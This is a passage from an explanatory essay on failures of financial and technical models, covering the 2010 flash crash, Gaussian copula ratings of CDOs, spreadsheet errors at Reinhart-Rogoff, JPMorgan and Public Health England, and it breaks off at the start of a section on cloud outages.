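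$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \varphi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \delta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{20}\beta_i\,\Delta p_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *y* is the number of contracts the group holds in second *t*, and Δ*p* is the change in price. The coefficients β measure how the group's buying or selling relates to price changes in the same second and each of the previous 20. A negative δ means the group tends to sell off what it has accumulated. The economists then tested whether any of these coefficients changed during the crash.

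As prices fell, the 16 fast traders mostly kept to their pattern of the three days before, buying a little and soon selling it, while the slower Market Makers changed theirs. The fast traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. During the fall, investors selling to reduce their holdings outsold those buying to keep by about 34,000 contracts, which was more than the fast traders were ever going to absorb. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply.

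If this is right, a regulator who had watched the fast traders on the three previous days would have known accurately how they traded, but would not necessarily have foreseen the crash. However, the data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who withdrew buy orders, and the fall lasted only 13 minutes, which makes a change harder to detect. The study also does not independently confirm the official report, because the report drew on the study's first version. All four economists had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

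### Objections to the official account

CME Group (2010), the exchange where the fund sold its contracts, disputed the fund's importance, saying that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it did more than half of its selling while prices were recovering.

These figures are compatible with the official ones, in which the fund sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. But a share of volume is a poor measure of selling pressure when traders are repeatedly selling the same contracts to each other. The fast traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so 35,000 was a lot to sell in 13 minutes.

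According to ai-CIO, the data company Nanex called the fund's program "very well behaved" and said it stopped completely when prices fell sharply. Nanex blamed the crash on other firms that bought the contracts and then dumped them, 2,000 or more at a time. Its founder also disputed that the program had no price limit, according to The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May*. Nanex argued that the fund only waited for buyers to come to it, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from the finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

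Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation concerns the links between markets. Normally an arbitrageur buys from a large seller in one market and resells in others, so the seller reaches buyers in those markets too. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that seconds before the crash, prices for the same thing drifted unusually far apart between markets, which suggests that arbitrageurs had pulled back. The fund would then have been selling only to buyers in its own market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks where these gaps first appeared were also the first to crash. That timing fits the explanation, but the abstract of their paper, *The Flash Crash*, calls the evidence only "suggestive". Their explanation also contradicts part of the official account, in which busy arbitrageurs spread the fall.

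In 2015 American authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had also contributed to the crash by spoofing, or placing large orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of E-mini orders, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Sell orders had piled up, but at prices far from the market, where such imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. They found the official explanation consistent with the data but could not rule out that some firm's program had reacted to the distant orders, because firms keep their programs secret.

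*Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (Nautilus, 2015), by the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the philosopher James Weatherall, dismisses the search for a culprit. Borrowing Perrow's terms, it argues that the market had become so complex and tightly coupled that almost any ordinary event could have set off the crash, as one more grain can start an avalanche on a sandpile. This would explain why a routine sale had such an extraordinary result, but it is hard to test because any trigger would fit. The fund's sale probably triggered the crash, and the way other firms' programs responded explains why the fall was so large.

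### Automatic brakes

The five-second pause came from an existing exchange safeguard called stop logic. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's computers calculate that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, they suspend trading. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

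CME Group credits the pause with the recovery, and the two came strikingly close together. But Aldrich and colleagues point to a change in the data feed at nearly the same moment. Reports of trades in the main S&P 500 index fund had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have helped the data catch up.

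Regulators acted before the argument was settled. By June 2010 they had begun a trial of circuit breakers, rules that halt trading in a share after a sudden large move, and in September they began a trial of rules for cancelling mistaken trades, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. In November the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders before they reach the market. Knight later broke this rule and was the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

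In 2012 the SEC approved two broader safeguards. One keeps each stock's price within a moving band around its recent price and halts trading in that stock if the price stays at the edge of the band. The other halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, does so again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%.

The evidence on how well these brakes work is mixed. In March 2020 the 7% rule halted the market on four days. Those falls followed real news about the pandemic, so we can learn little from them about whether a halt would break a feedback loop like the one in 2010. Sudden price swings have also continued elsewhere. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a "flash rally" in October 2014 in US government bonds, which these brakes do not cover.

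Halting trading in one share at a time can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 such halts, many of them on funds that hold baskets of shares. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but that morning they struggled to do so because some of those shares, or the fund itself, had stopped trading.

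## Credit models before the 2008 financial crisis

Knight's failure and the flash crash were both over within an hour, but the mistakes that banks and rating agencies made about mortgage securities built up for years before the losses came in 2007 and 2008. Many of these mistakes involved Gaussian copulas, a family of statistical models for estimating how likely borrowers are to default at the same time. People still had the code and knew the mathematics, which specialists published in trade magazines, but someone could understand the formula perfectly and still not know which numbers to put into it.

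### Pools and tranches

To make a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a bank sets up a separate company that buys a pool of loans or bonds. The company pays for them by selling investors its own securities, in layers called tranches. The pool's losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the next one only when the lowest has lost everything. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest because they take more risk.

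Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give an example with two bonds. Each pays $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools the bonds and issues two tranches against them. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay, while the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (0.1 × 0.1) and the junior tranche has a 19% chance. The bank has turned two risky bonds into one fairly safe security and one that is riskier than either bond.

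This works only to the extent that the bonds default independently. If they always default together, the senior tranche is as risky as either bond. Pooling also magnifies errors in estimating each bond's risk. If each bond's true chance of default is 20% rather than 10%, the senior tranche's chance quadruples from 1% to 4%.

Investors relied on credit rating agencies, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to tell them how safe a tranche was. For about a century the agencies had mostly graded one borrower at a time, but to grade CDOs they also had to know whether borrowers would default together. Fitch reported in 2007 that about 60% of the world's structured products (CDOs and similar securities) had AAA ratings, the highest grade, compared with less than 1% of corporate debt issues.

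### The one-factor Gaussian copula

*'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who between 1987 and 1991 worked out the losses on a large pool of similar loans. In 1997 the bank J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a program that used much the same mathematics. David Li, who had trained in actuarial science, then extended the approach to cover when borrowers default as well as whether they do. He borrowed copulas, functions that combine separate probabilities into a joint one, from work on married couples, where one spouse's death can raise the other's chance of dying.

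In the simplest version, each borrower *i* ends the period with a score:

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

*M* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal (Gaussian) bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A borrower defaults if their score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the overall chance of default is *p*.

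Once *M* is known, borrowers differ only in their luck, so their defaults are independent. In a very large pool, the share of loans that default is then:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed number is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ turns that probability back into *x*. The threshold is Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Suppose *p* is 5%, which puts the threshold at −1.645, and the economy has a one-in-a-hundred bad year, for which *M* is −2.33. If ρ is 0.2, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.447 × 2.33, or about −0.60. Dividing by 0.894 gives −0.67, and Φ(−0.67) is about 25%. The same calculation for other values gives:

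| Correlation ρ | Loans that default in a middling year (*M* = 0) | Loans that default in a one-in-a-hundred bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50% |

Now take a tranche that bears losses only above 30% of the pool, and assume that lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan. In the bad year the tranche is untouched if ρ is 0 or 0.2. If ρ is 0.5, it bears 20 of the 50 points of loss and is worth 29% less. Over all possible years, the chance that it loses anything goes from about 1 in 230 when ρ is 0.2 to 1 in 28 when ρ is 0.5. (The same reasoning applies to a group of AI reviewers who tend to miss the same errors.)

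The column for middling years shows why ρ is so hard to estimate. The most dangerous of the three pools has the fewest defaults in an ordinary year. Until a bad year comes, an analyst who sees 1% of loans default every year can't tell whether they are safe, independent loans with a *p* of 1% or loans with a *p* of 5% and a ρ of 0.5.

### How repackaging multiplied the error

Banks sold the top tranches of mortgage securities easily but had trouble selling those rated around BBB. They therefore pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage securities in a new collateralized debt obligation (CDO) and divided it into tranches too. Coval and colleagues treat such CDOs as a form of "CDO-squared", a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs.

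To see what this does to mistakes, they simulated 40 CDOs of 100 bonds each. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recover half the value of a bond that defaults. In every CDO the bottom tranche takes the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche the next 6%, and the top tranche the rest. The 40 middle tranches then go into a new CDO with the same three layers. The table shows the ratings that the tranches would deserve, leaving out pluses and minuses, if one assumption about the bonds turned out to be wrong:

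| True state of the bonds | Middle tranche, ordinary CDO | Middle tranche, CDO-squared | Top tranche, CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (5% default, correlation 0.2) | BBB | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 0.4 | BB | B | AAA |
| Correlation 0.6 | B | C | AAA |
| 7.5% default | B | BBB | AAA |
| 10% default | CCC | below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% default | CC | below the scale | B |

The correlation here is between the defaults themselves, so 0.2 does not mean the same as a ρ of 0.2.

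If the bonds' default rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds stay in the BB range, but the middle tranche of the CDO-squared falls from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche loses half of its expected payoff, while the middle tranches of the ordinary CDOs lose only 8% of theirs. The AAA rating depended on the ordinary CDOs' middle tranches rarely failing together. Each of these 40 tranches has about a 2% chance of taking a loss, and the bottom layer of the CDO-squared can absorb the complete loss of two. If each had a 10% chance of a loss, about four would fail on average, and complete losses on four would be more than the bottom layer could absorb.

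The simulation understates the risk because Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. This assumption is why the top tranche of the CDO-squared keeps its AAA rating even when the correlation within each pool triples. Real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices, so a national fall in prices could hit every pool at once. Such a fall was a common-mode failure for securities whose safety came from spreading risk.

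### How the agencies chose their numbers

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, identifies two main mistakes in the rating agencies' models. The agencies assumed that a pool of many mortgage securities was well diversified, although the securities were similar. They also based each CDO's rating on their own ratings of the securities inside it, so an error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

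The correlations were largely guesswork. Gary Witt, a former managing director of Moody's, testified that a model that assumed defaults were independent was still in use for CDOs of this kind in 2000 (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010). Standard & Poor's released a Gaussian copula program in November 2001. It set the correlation between two securities based on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records) at 0.3, the same as for two companies in the same industry (MacKenzie and Spears, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, 2013).

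Credit modelers had little other evidence to use. Records of subprime securities began only in the 1990s and covered one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices. As in the worked example, the analysts had no bad year in their data, so nobody knew how these loans would behave in a national housing slump.

Some of the weaknesses, though, were easy to discover. Coval and colleagues quote the head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, who described a conference call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. When a colleague of his asked what would happen if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, they said the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Fitch evidently knew where its model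 would fail and kept using it. Moody's had a more ordinary software problem. In May 2008 it acknowledged that a bug in one of its models had led it to give AAA ratings to billions of dollars of securities.

Understaffing and commercial incentives may help explain why the agencies did not look harder. Witt told the Commission that his group at Moody's was short of staff, had "almost no ability to do meaningful research" and had to develop new methods in its spare time. Yet the combined revenue of the three largest agencies doubled from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to an investigation by a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The banks that issued CDOs paid for the ratings and could choose which agencies to use. In 2007 an analyst at one agency complained that its model missed half of a deal's risk, adding that a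 deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

In 2005, a committee at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had judged the conflict of interest no worse for these products than for ordinary bonds, because agencies had reputations to protect. That judgment now looks far too optimistic. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs actually received. Following the formula more closely would have produced better ratings, so it was not solely to blame.

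Moody's alone rated $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2007 it downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities, and 14% of those first rated AAA. Twenty-seven of 30 AAA tranches that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell to junk. The Commission found that the firms with the greatest losses, such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG, had believed their own models and kept or insured the tranches that seemed safest.

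Moody's eventually replaced its assumed correlations with ones two to three times as high. In the worked example, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the share of loans that default in a bad year.

### Bad assets that a buyer cannot find

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed that even a careful buyer who has the right model and knows exactly what each CDO contains may be unable, in practice, to avoid being cheated.

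Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives* explains the result with a seller who builds 1,000 CDOs from 1,000 classes of mortgages. The seller knows that a few of the classes are "lemons", which will default heavily. Buyers know roughly how many lemons there are, but not which ones. If the seller distributes the classes at random, each CDO gets a few lemons and its lower tranches absorb the losses. A dishonest seller can instead put enough extra lemons into a few CDOs that the losses reach their senior tranches.

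Tampering leaves a trace in a diagram with a dot for every mortgage class on the left, a dot for every CDO on the right, and a line wherever a CDO contains a class. Certain classes and certain CDOs have slightly more lines between them than chance would produce, but the seller can keep the excess too small for simple counts to reveal. The buyer then has to search for an unusually densely connected group of dots, a problem that computer scientists call densest subgraph and believe to be intractable. Checking every group is infeasible, since there are more than 10²³ ways to pick just ten CDOs out of 1,000.

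Arora and colleagues found that CDOs can worsen the disadvantage of buyers who know less than the seller. Economists had usually thought that CDOs protect these buyers, because a senior tranche keeps most of its value whichever loans go bad.

The result rests on the widely held assumption that the search is hard in typical cases. It is not evidence that any bank did this, and wrong estimates of correlations and default rates could have produced the losses of 2007 and 2008 without any tampering. A buyer could presumably prevent this by having someone trustworthy assign the loans at random. But unlike the faults at RBS and Knight, which a test would have revealed, the tampering would remain hidden even if the seller published every detail and the buyer studied them all.

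### Did users misunderstand the model, or know its flaws?

The best-known account of the Gaussian copula is the WIRED article *Recipe for Disaster: The Formula that Killed Wall Street* (Salmon, 2009). Salmon writes that people had warned about the formula's limits, but the managers who could have acted did not understand the arguments among their quants, the mathematicians who build financial models. The outputs came from "black box" computer models, and the profits made people less willing to question them.

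MacKenzie and Spears, sociologists of finance, found something different among the quants themselves. They and a colleague interviewed 114 people in or around the market, including 29 quants. They spoke to eight of the quants before the crisis, and five gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and one called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth, a junior quant, liked its convenience but admitted it tended to underestimate extreme events.

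Their main complaint was technical. A pool of loans should have one correlation, regardless of tranche, but to reproduce the market prices of a CDO's tranches, quants always had to assume a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones.

The standard copula model stayed in use partly because of how banks paid traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 when the model values it at 95. If the bank records the profit of 5 at once, all of it counts towards this year's bonus. If the bank spreads the profit over ten years, the trader gets credit for only 0.5 a year and will probably leave before the deal ends. After the collapse in 2001 of the energy company Enron, which had booked future profits freely, auditors wanted evidence before a bank recorded such profits immediately. The bank had to base its valuation on numbers observable in the market and show that it had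 hedged the deal, or offset its risks. Auditors accepted a correlation calculated from market prices with the standard copula, and risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a deal was properly hedged.

A quant with a better model would therefore have looked wrong. The quant's bank would have held different hedges from those its risk controllers expected, and it might have lost money for years while everyone else set prices with the old model. J.P. Morgan's quants developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it only about a year later, because everyone else was using it. One quant described the model's most important role as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

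There was also a warning in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk and a popular trade in CDO tranches went wrong. On some days, no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices. Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but the market soon settled and the quants went on as before.

Only five quants gave opinions before the crisis, and nearly all the interviews are anonymous. Their criticisms are nevertheless more convincing than later ones, because they could not have come from hindsight. But these criticisms alone do not explain the disaster, because the quants mostly worked on CDOs of corporate debt, which lost a great deal but not enough to destroy a large bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at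 UBS.

For mortgage CDOs, how firms divided the work mattered more than bonuses for traders in corporate debt. At each rating agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. The CDO group fed the first group's ratings into a slightly modified version of its method for corporate debt. At the banks, mortgage CDOs often belonged to departments that did little mathematical modelling of their own. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare, as the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

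Salmon's account fits people like these quite well, and the quants' testimony fits the derivatives departments. Knowledge of the model's weaknesses was therefore divided, since the people who understood them best were mostly not responsible for the products that did the worst damage. Even the quants' favourite complaint, about the mismatch between tranches, was not a warning that subprime borrowers across the country might default together.

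Ignorance only partly explains what happened with the mortgage CDOs, too. The agencies let banks download their rating programs, and two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used software to search for the pool of securities that paid the most interest while still earning a large AAA tranche. Securities that investors consider riskier generally pay more interest, so these searches tended to pick the ones whose risks the agencies had most underestimated. Demand from CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of the riskier mortgage tranches, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. Using the models thus helped make the loans worse than those in the records on which the agencies had based their ratings.

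Goldman Sachs was a partial exception. It estimated the risks of mortgage CDOs from current market prices rather than from past defaults, and it began getting out of subprime in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suspect the two were connected, but lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

Banks kept using the Gaussian copula after the crisis. In 2007 and 2008 it failed to match market prices more often than it had in 2005. Quants had usually assumed that lenders would recover 40% of a defaulted debt whatever the economy was doing. They changed the model to assume lower recoveries in bad times, and it then worked on most days. Banks found changing the model cheaper than teaching their traders, accountants and risk controllers to use a different one.

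## Spreadsheet errors behind large decisions

Rating agencies made flawed assumptions about mortgage defaults partly because they had no records of a national housing slump. Spreadsheet errors are much easier to find than flaws like these, since anyone who has the file can click on a cell and read its formula. Yet some have lasted for months or years in work that governments and banks relied on, because nobody who had the file checked it.

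### Reinhart and Rogoff on public debt

*Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, compared economic growth in countries with different levels of government debt. It reported that in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, growth averaged about 3% to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, but −0.1% when debt was higher. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely. It was the only evidence on the effects of high debt in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed.

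Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce these results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of his supervisors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed that the student was wrong, not the eminent economists, and pushed him for a month before believing him. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their data online, but without the exact series, years and methods they used. In April 2013 Herndon asked for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it.

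Reinhart and Rogoff's formula for averaging the countries' growth covered rows 30 to 44, but the data ran to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, separated the effect of this error from the effects of two deliberate choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They had also averaged each country's high-debt years before averaging across countries, so a country with one such year counted as much as a country with 19. Herndon and his colleagues gave every year in every country the same weight.

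| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All data, every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Range error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Range error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range error and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error | −0.1% |

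Each of the three changes alone lowers average growth by only 0.3 percentage points, but together they lower it by 2.2, mainly because of New Zealand. Its economy grew by 8% to 12% in three of the four excluded years and shrank by 9.9% in the other. Excluding those years left it with only one high-debt year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Somebody miscopied this figure into the summary sheet as 7.9%. The seven countries left in the high-debt group had average growth of 2.9%, 2.4%, 2.4%, 1.0%, 0.7%, −2.0% and −7.9%, for a mean of −0.1%. Without New Zealand, the mean is 1.2%.

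The range error accounts for between 0.2 and 0.5 points of the 2.3-point difference, depending on which of the other changes one makes first. The choices about years and weights had a larger effect. The World Economic Forum therefore exaggerates when it says that a basic Excel error led to the −0.1% figure.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error and published corrections in May 2013. They defended their weighting and said they had always relied more on medians, which extreme years affect less. Their original medians showed growth falling from 2.9% to 1.6% once debt passed 90% of GDP, but in their corrected version it fell only to 2.5%. They also accepted that growth does not drop sharply at any clear threshold. Herndon and colleagues complained that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained why they had kept America's bad post-war years while excluding good ones elsewhere.

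Weighting by country has some merit because, as the critics acknowledged, 19 consecutive years in Britain may not provide 19 times as much information as one year elsewhere. With all the data included and the errors corrected, Reinhart and Rogoff's weighting gives growth of 1.9% for countries with debts above 90% of GDP, against 3.0% for those with debts of 60% to 90%. High-debt countries did grow more slowly on average, but this doesn't establish that debt was the cause, since a recession also increases debt.

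### The London Whale's risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The trader Bruno Iksil had taken such large positions that other traders called him the London Whale. Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss* reproduces a news report which says a formula that understated risks contributed to the loss.

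The formula belonged to a value-at-risk (VaR) model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. For example, a one-day VaR of $5 million at the 95% level means the portfolio should lose more than $5 million on only one day in 20. The bank's Chief Investment Office, where Iksil worked, had developed a new model in 2011 as a series of Excel spreadsheets. According to the bank's report, as quoted by the project management consultancy Calleam, staff filled them in "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another".

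The model used the day-to-day changes in certain rates, including the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a borrower who has not yet defaulted will do so in the next short period. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 1 point and the average is 2.5%, so the relative change should be 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. The spreadsheet would divide by the sum of the two rates instead, giving 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halved every change and made the rates look half as volatile as they were.

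Suppose a portfolio loses $1 million for each 1% relative rise in the rate. If daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4%, the 95% VaR is 1.645 × 4 × $1 million, or about $6.6 million. Halving the changes reduces the VaR to $3.3 million. The bank would expect to lose more than $3.3 million on one day in 20, but would do so on about one day in five.

JPMorgan discovered the error only after its losses had made it re-examine the model, partly because of who had built and run it. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarises the Senate's investigation, the analyst who wrote the model and then ran it worked for the traders, was under pressure to hurry and had never built a VaR model before. A risk committee had approved the model, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, but the Senate investigators called it untested. The error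 probably also escaped notice because it understated the traders' risk. They would have had every reason to check the spreadsheet line by line if it had doubled their apparent risk.

It's hard to say how much of the $6.2 billion loss the formula caused. The bank lost the money on the trades, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) notes that the bank's report put only part of the blame on the spreadsheet. Halving one input also doesn't necessarily halve the VaR of a complicated portfolio. According to CFO, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, so they might not have stopped the trades even if the model had given them the right number.

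### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, laboratories in England sent positive COVID-19 test results to Public Health England, a government agency, which passed them to the national contact tracing service. Tracers asked infected people whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases, or 15% to 20% of the total, did not reach the tracers on time. The patients got their results as usual.

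The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* explains that the agency loaded the laboratories' text files into Excel templates in an old format, XLS, which holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases, and the rest were left off. Baroness Harding, who ran the tracing service, denied in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee that an old format was to blame. She wrote that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold and had not been uploaded. On either account, the number of tests outgrew a limit on file size. She also wrote that the service already had automated and manual checks, but these evidently missed the problem for a week.

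The loss affected some districts more than others, more or less by chance, and this gave economists a natural experiment. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, first had to work out where the missing cases were. For tests taken between 20 and 27 September, they compared the number of cases in each district that the government had published by 2 October with the final number it published weeks later. They counted the difference, 7,242 cases in all, as late referrals. They then compared 315 districts before and after the failure, with an equation much like Navarrete's for unemployment pay:

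$$y_{it} = \theta\,(\text{Late}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta' X_{it} + \eta_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is new infections or deaths per person in district *i* at time *t*, *Late* is the district's late referrals per person, and *Post* is 1 once the failure has begun. The last three terms serve the same purpose as in Navarrete's equation, with districts in place of states. *X* allows districts with different infection levels before the failure to follow different paths afterwards. The coefficient θ measures the extra infections or deaths per day associated with each late referral. For infections, θ was about 0.6, or about 25 extra infections per late referral over six weeks.

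As a further check, Fetzer and Graeber paired districts where the epidemic had been developing similarly. Adur and Watford, for example, were close matches, but Adur had 6.3 late referrals per 100,000 people and Watford 3.4. Across their methods, they estimated that the failure was associated with 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths. They warned against taking these numbers at face value, because infections spread between districts and do not grow linearly. The abstract of their 2021 version reports that properly traced cases were associated with 63% fewer later infections than missed cases.

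A later study found much less harm. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used individual patient records to compare 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 cases from the same days that had reached the tracers normally. Tracing took six days after the test for the delayed cases and three for the others. The researchers followed the patients' contacts, and the contacts of any who became infected. Among the contacts of infected contacts, 7.9% of those who did not live with the person who exposed them caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other group. But most reported contacts did share a home, where isolating does less good, and overall infection rates were almost the same. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups.

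The difference of two percentage points applied to 1,388 people, so it amounts to about 28 extra infections. That is far from 125,000, even allowing for everyone those people went on to infect. Findlater and colleagues suggest that the earlier estimate may be too high because infections were already rising faster in some regions. However, their method misses contacts whom patients did not report, and there were too few deaths to detect a small difference. Some of the researchers also worked for the agency that replaced Public Health England. The delay probably caused extra infections, but the larger estimates seem hard to reconcile with an average delay of three days.

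### How common are spreadsheet errors?

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, collected evidence for *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) from experiments in which people built a spreadsheet for a problem with a known answer, and from audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using. The more recent audits found errors in nearly nine out of ten spreadsheets, although typically only a few per cent of the cells were wrong.

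The two figures are compatible. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 formulas, an error is almost certain.

Most of these errors may be harmless. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson, of Dartmouth College, audited 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in about 1% to 2% of the formula cells. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2009) reports their study of 25 more, in which they measured how much each error changed the results. Many errors changed nothing, and others affected only unimportant parts, but a few altered key results substantially. The proportion of spreadsheets with errors is therefore a poor guide to how many bad decisions they cause.

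But it is hard to know in advance which errors are harmless. Reinhart and Rogoff's range error, taken alone, changed average growth by no more than 0.1 percentage points in each of the three lower debt groups, and by 0.3 points in the highest, which was the group politicians cared about. Audits also miss some errors. Software can flag a range that stops five rows short of the data, but dividing by a sum is a legitimate operation, so an inspector could have spotted JPMorgan's error only by knowing that the modeller meant to divide by an average.

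### Who was able to check

Reinhart and Rogoff's error went uncorrected for three years while only they had the working file. Herndon and his supervisors published their critique 11 days after receiving the file. Outsiders could not have checked JPMorgan's model in the same way, because banks do not publish their trading models. The check had to come from employees who did not report to the traders.

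Public Health England could not have published its files either, since they contained patients' records, but it could have published more about the failure. Fetzer and Graeber had to estimate where the missing cases were because the government had not answered their freedom of information request for a breakdown by area. The statistician Sheila Bird, quoted by the Science Media Centre, asked how the problem had come to light. Harding's letter and the Health Secretary's statement to Parliament, Hancock's *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, record when the agency noticed it but not how. The agency could have seen the gap on the first day, without opening any patient's record, if the laboratories had reported how many positive results they sent each day and it had compared that number with how many it loaded.

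## Cloud systems no single engineer understands: the AWS outage of 2025 and the Microsoft outage of 2026

A large cloud service rents computing power, storage or finished programs to customers over the internet. It runs on more software than anyone could read, unlike Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, where one person could read every formula in an afternoon. Many teams build and constantly change the software, and automatic programs move traffic between machines without human approval.

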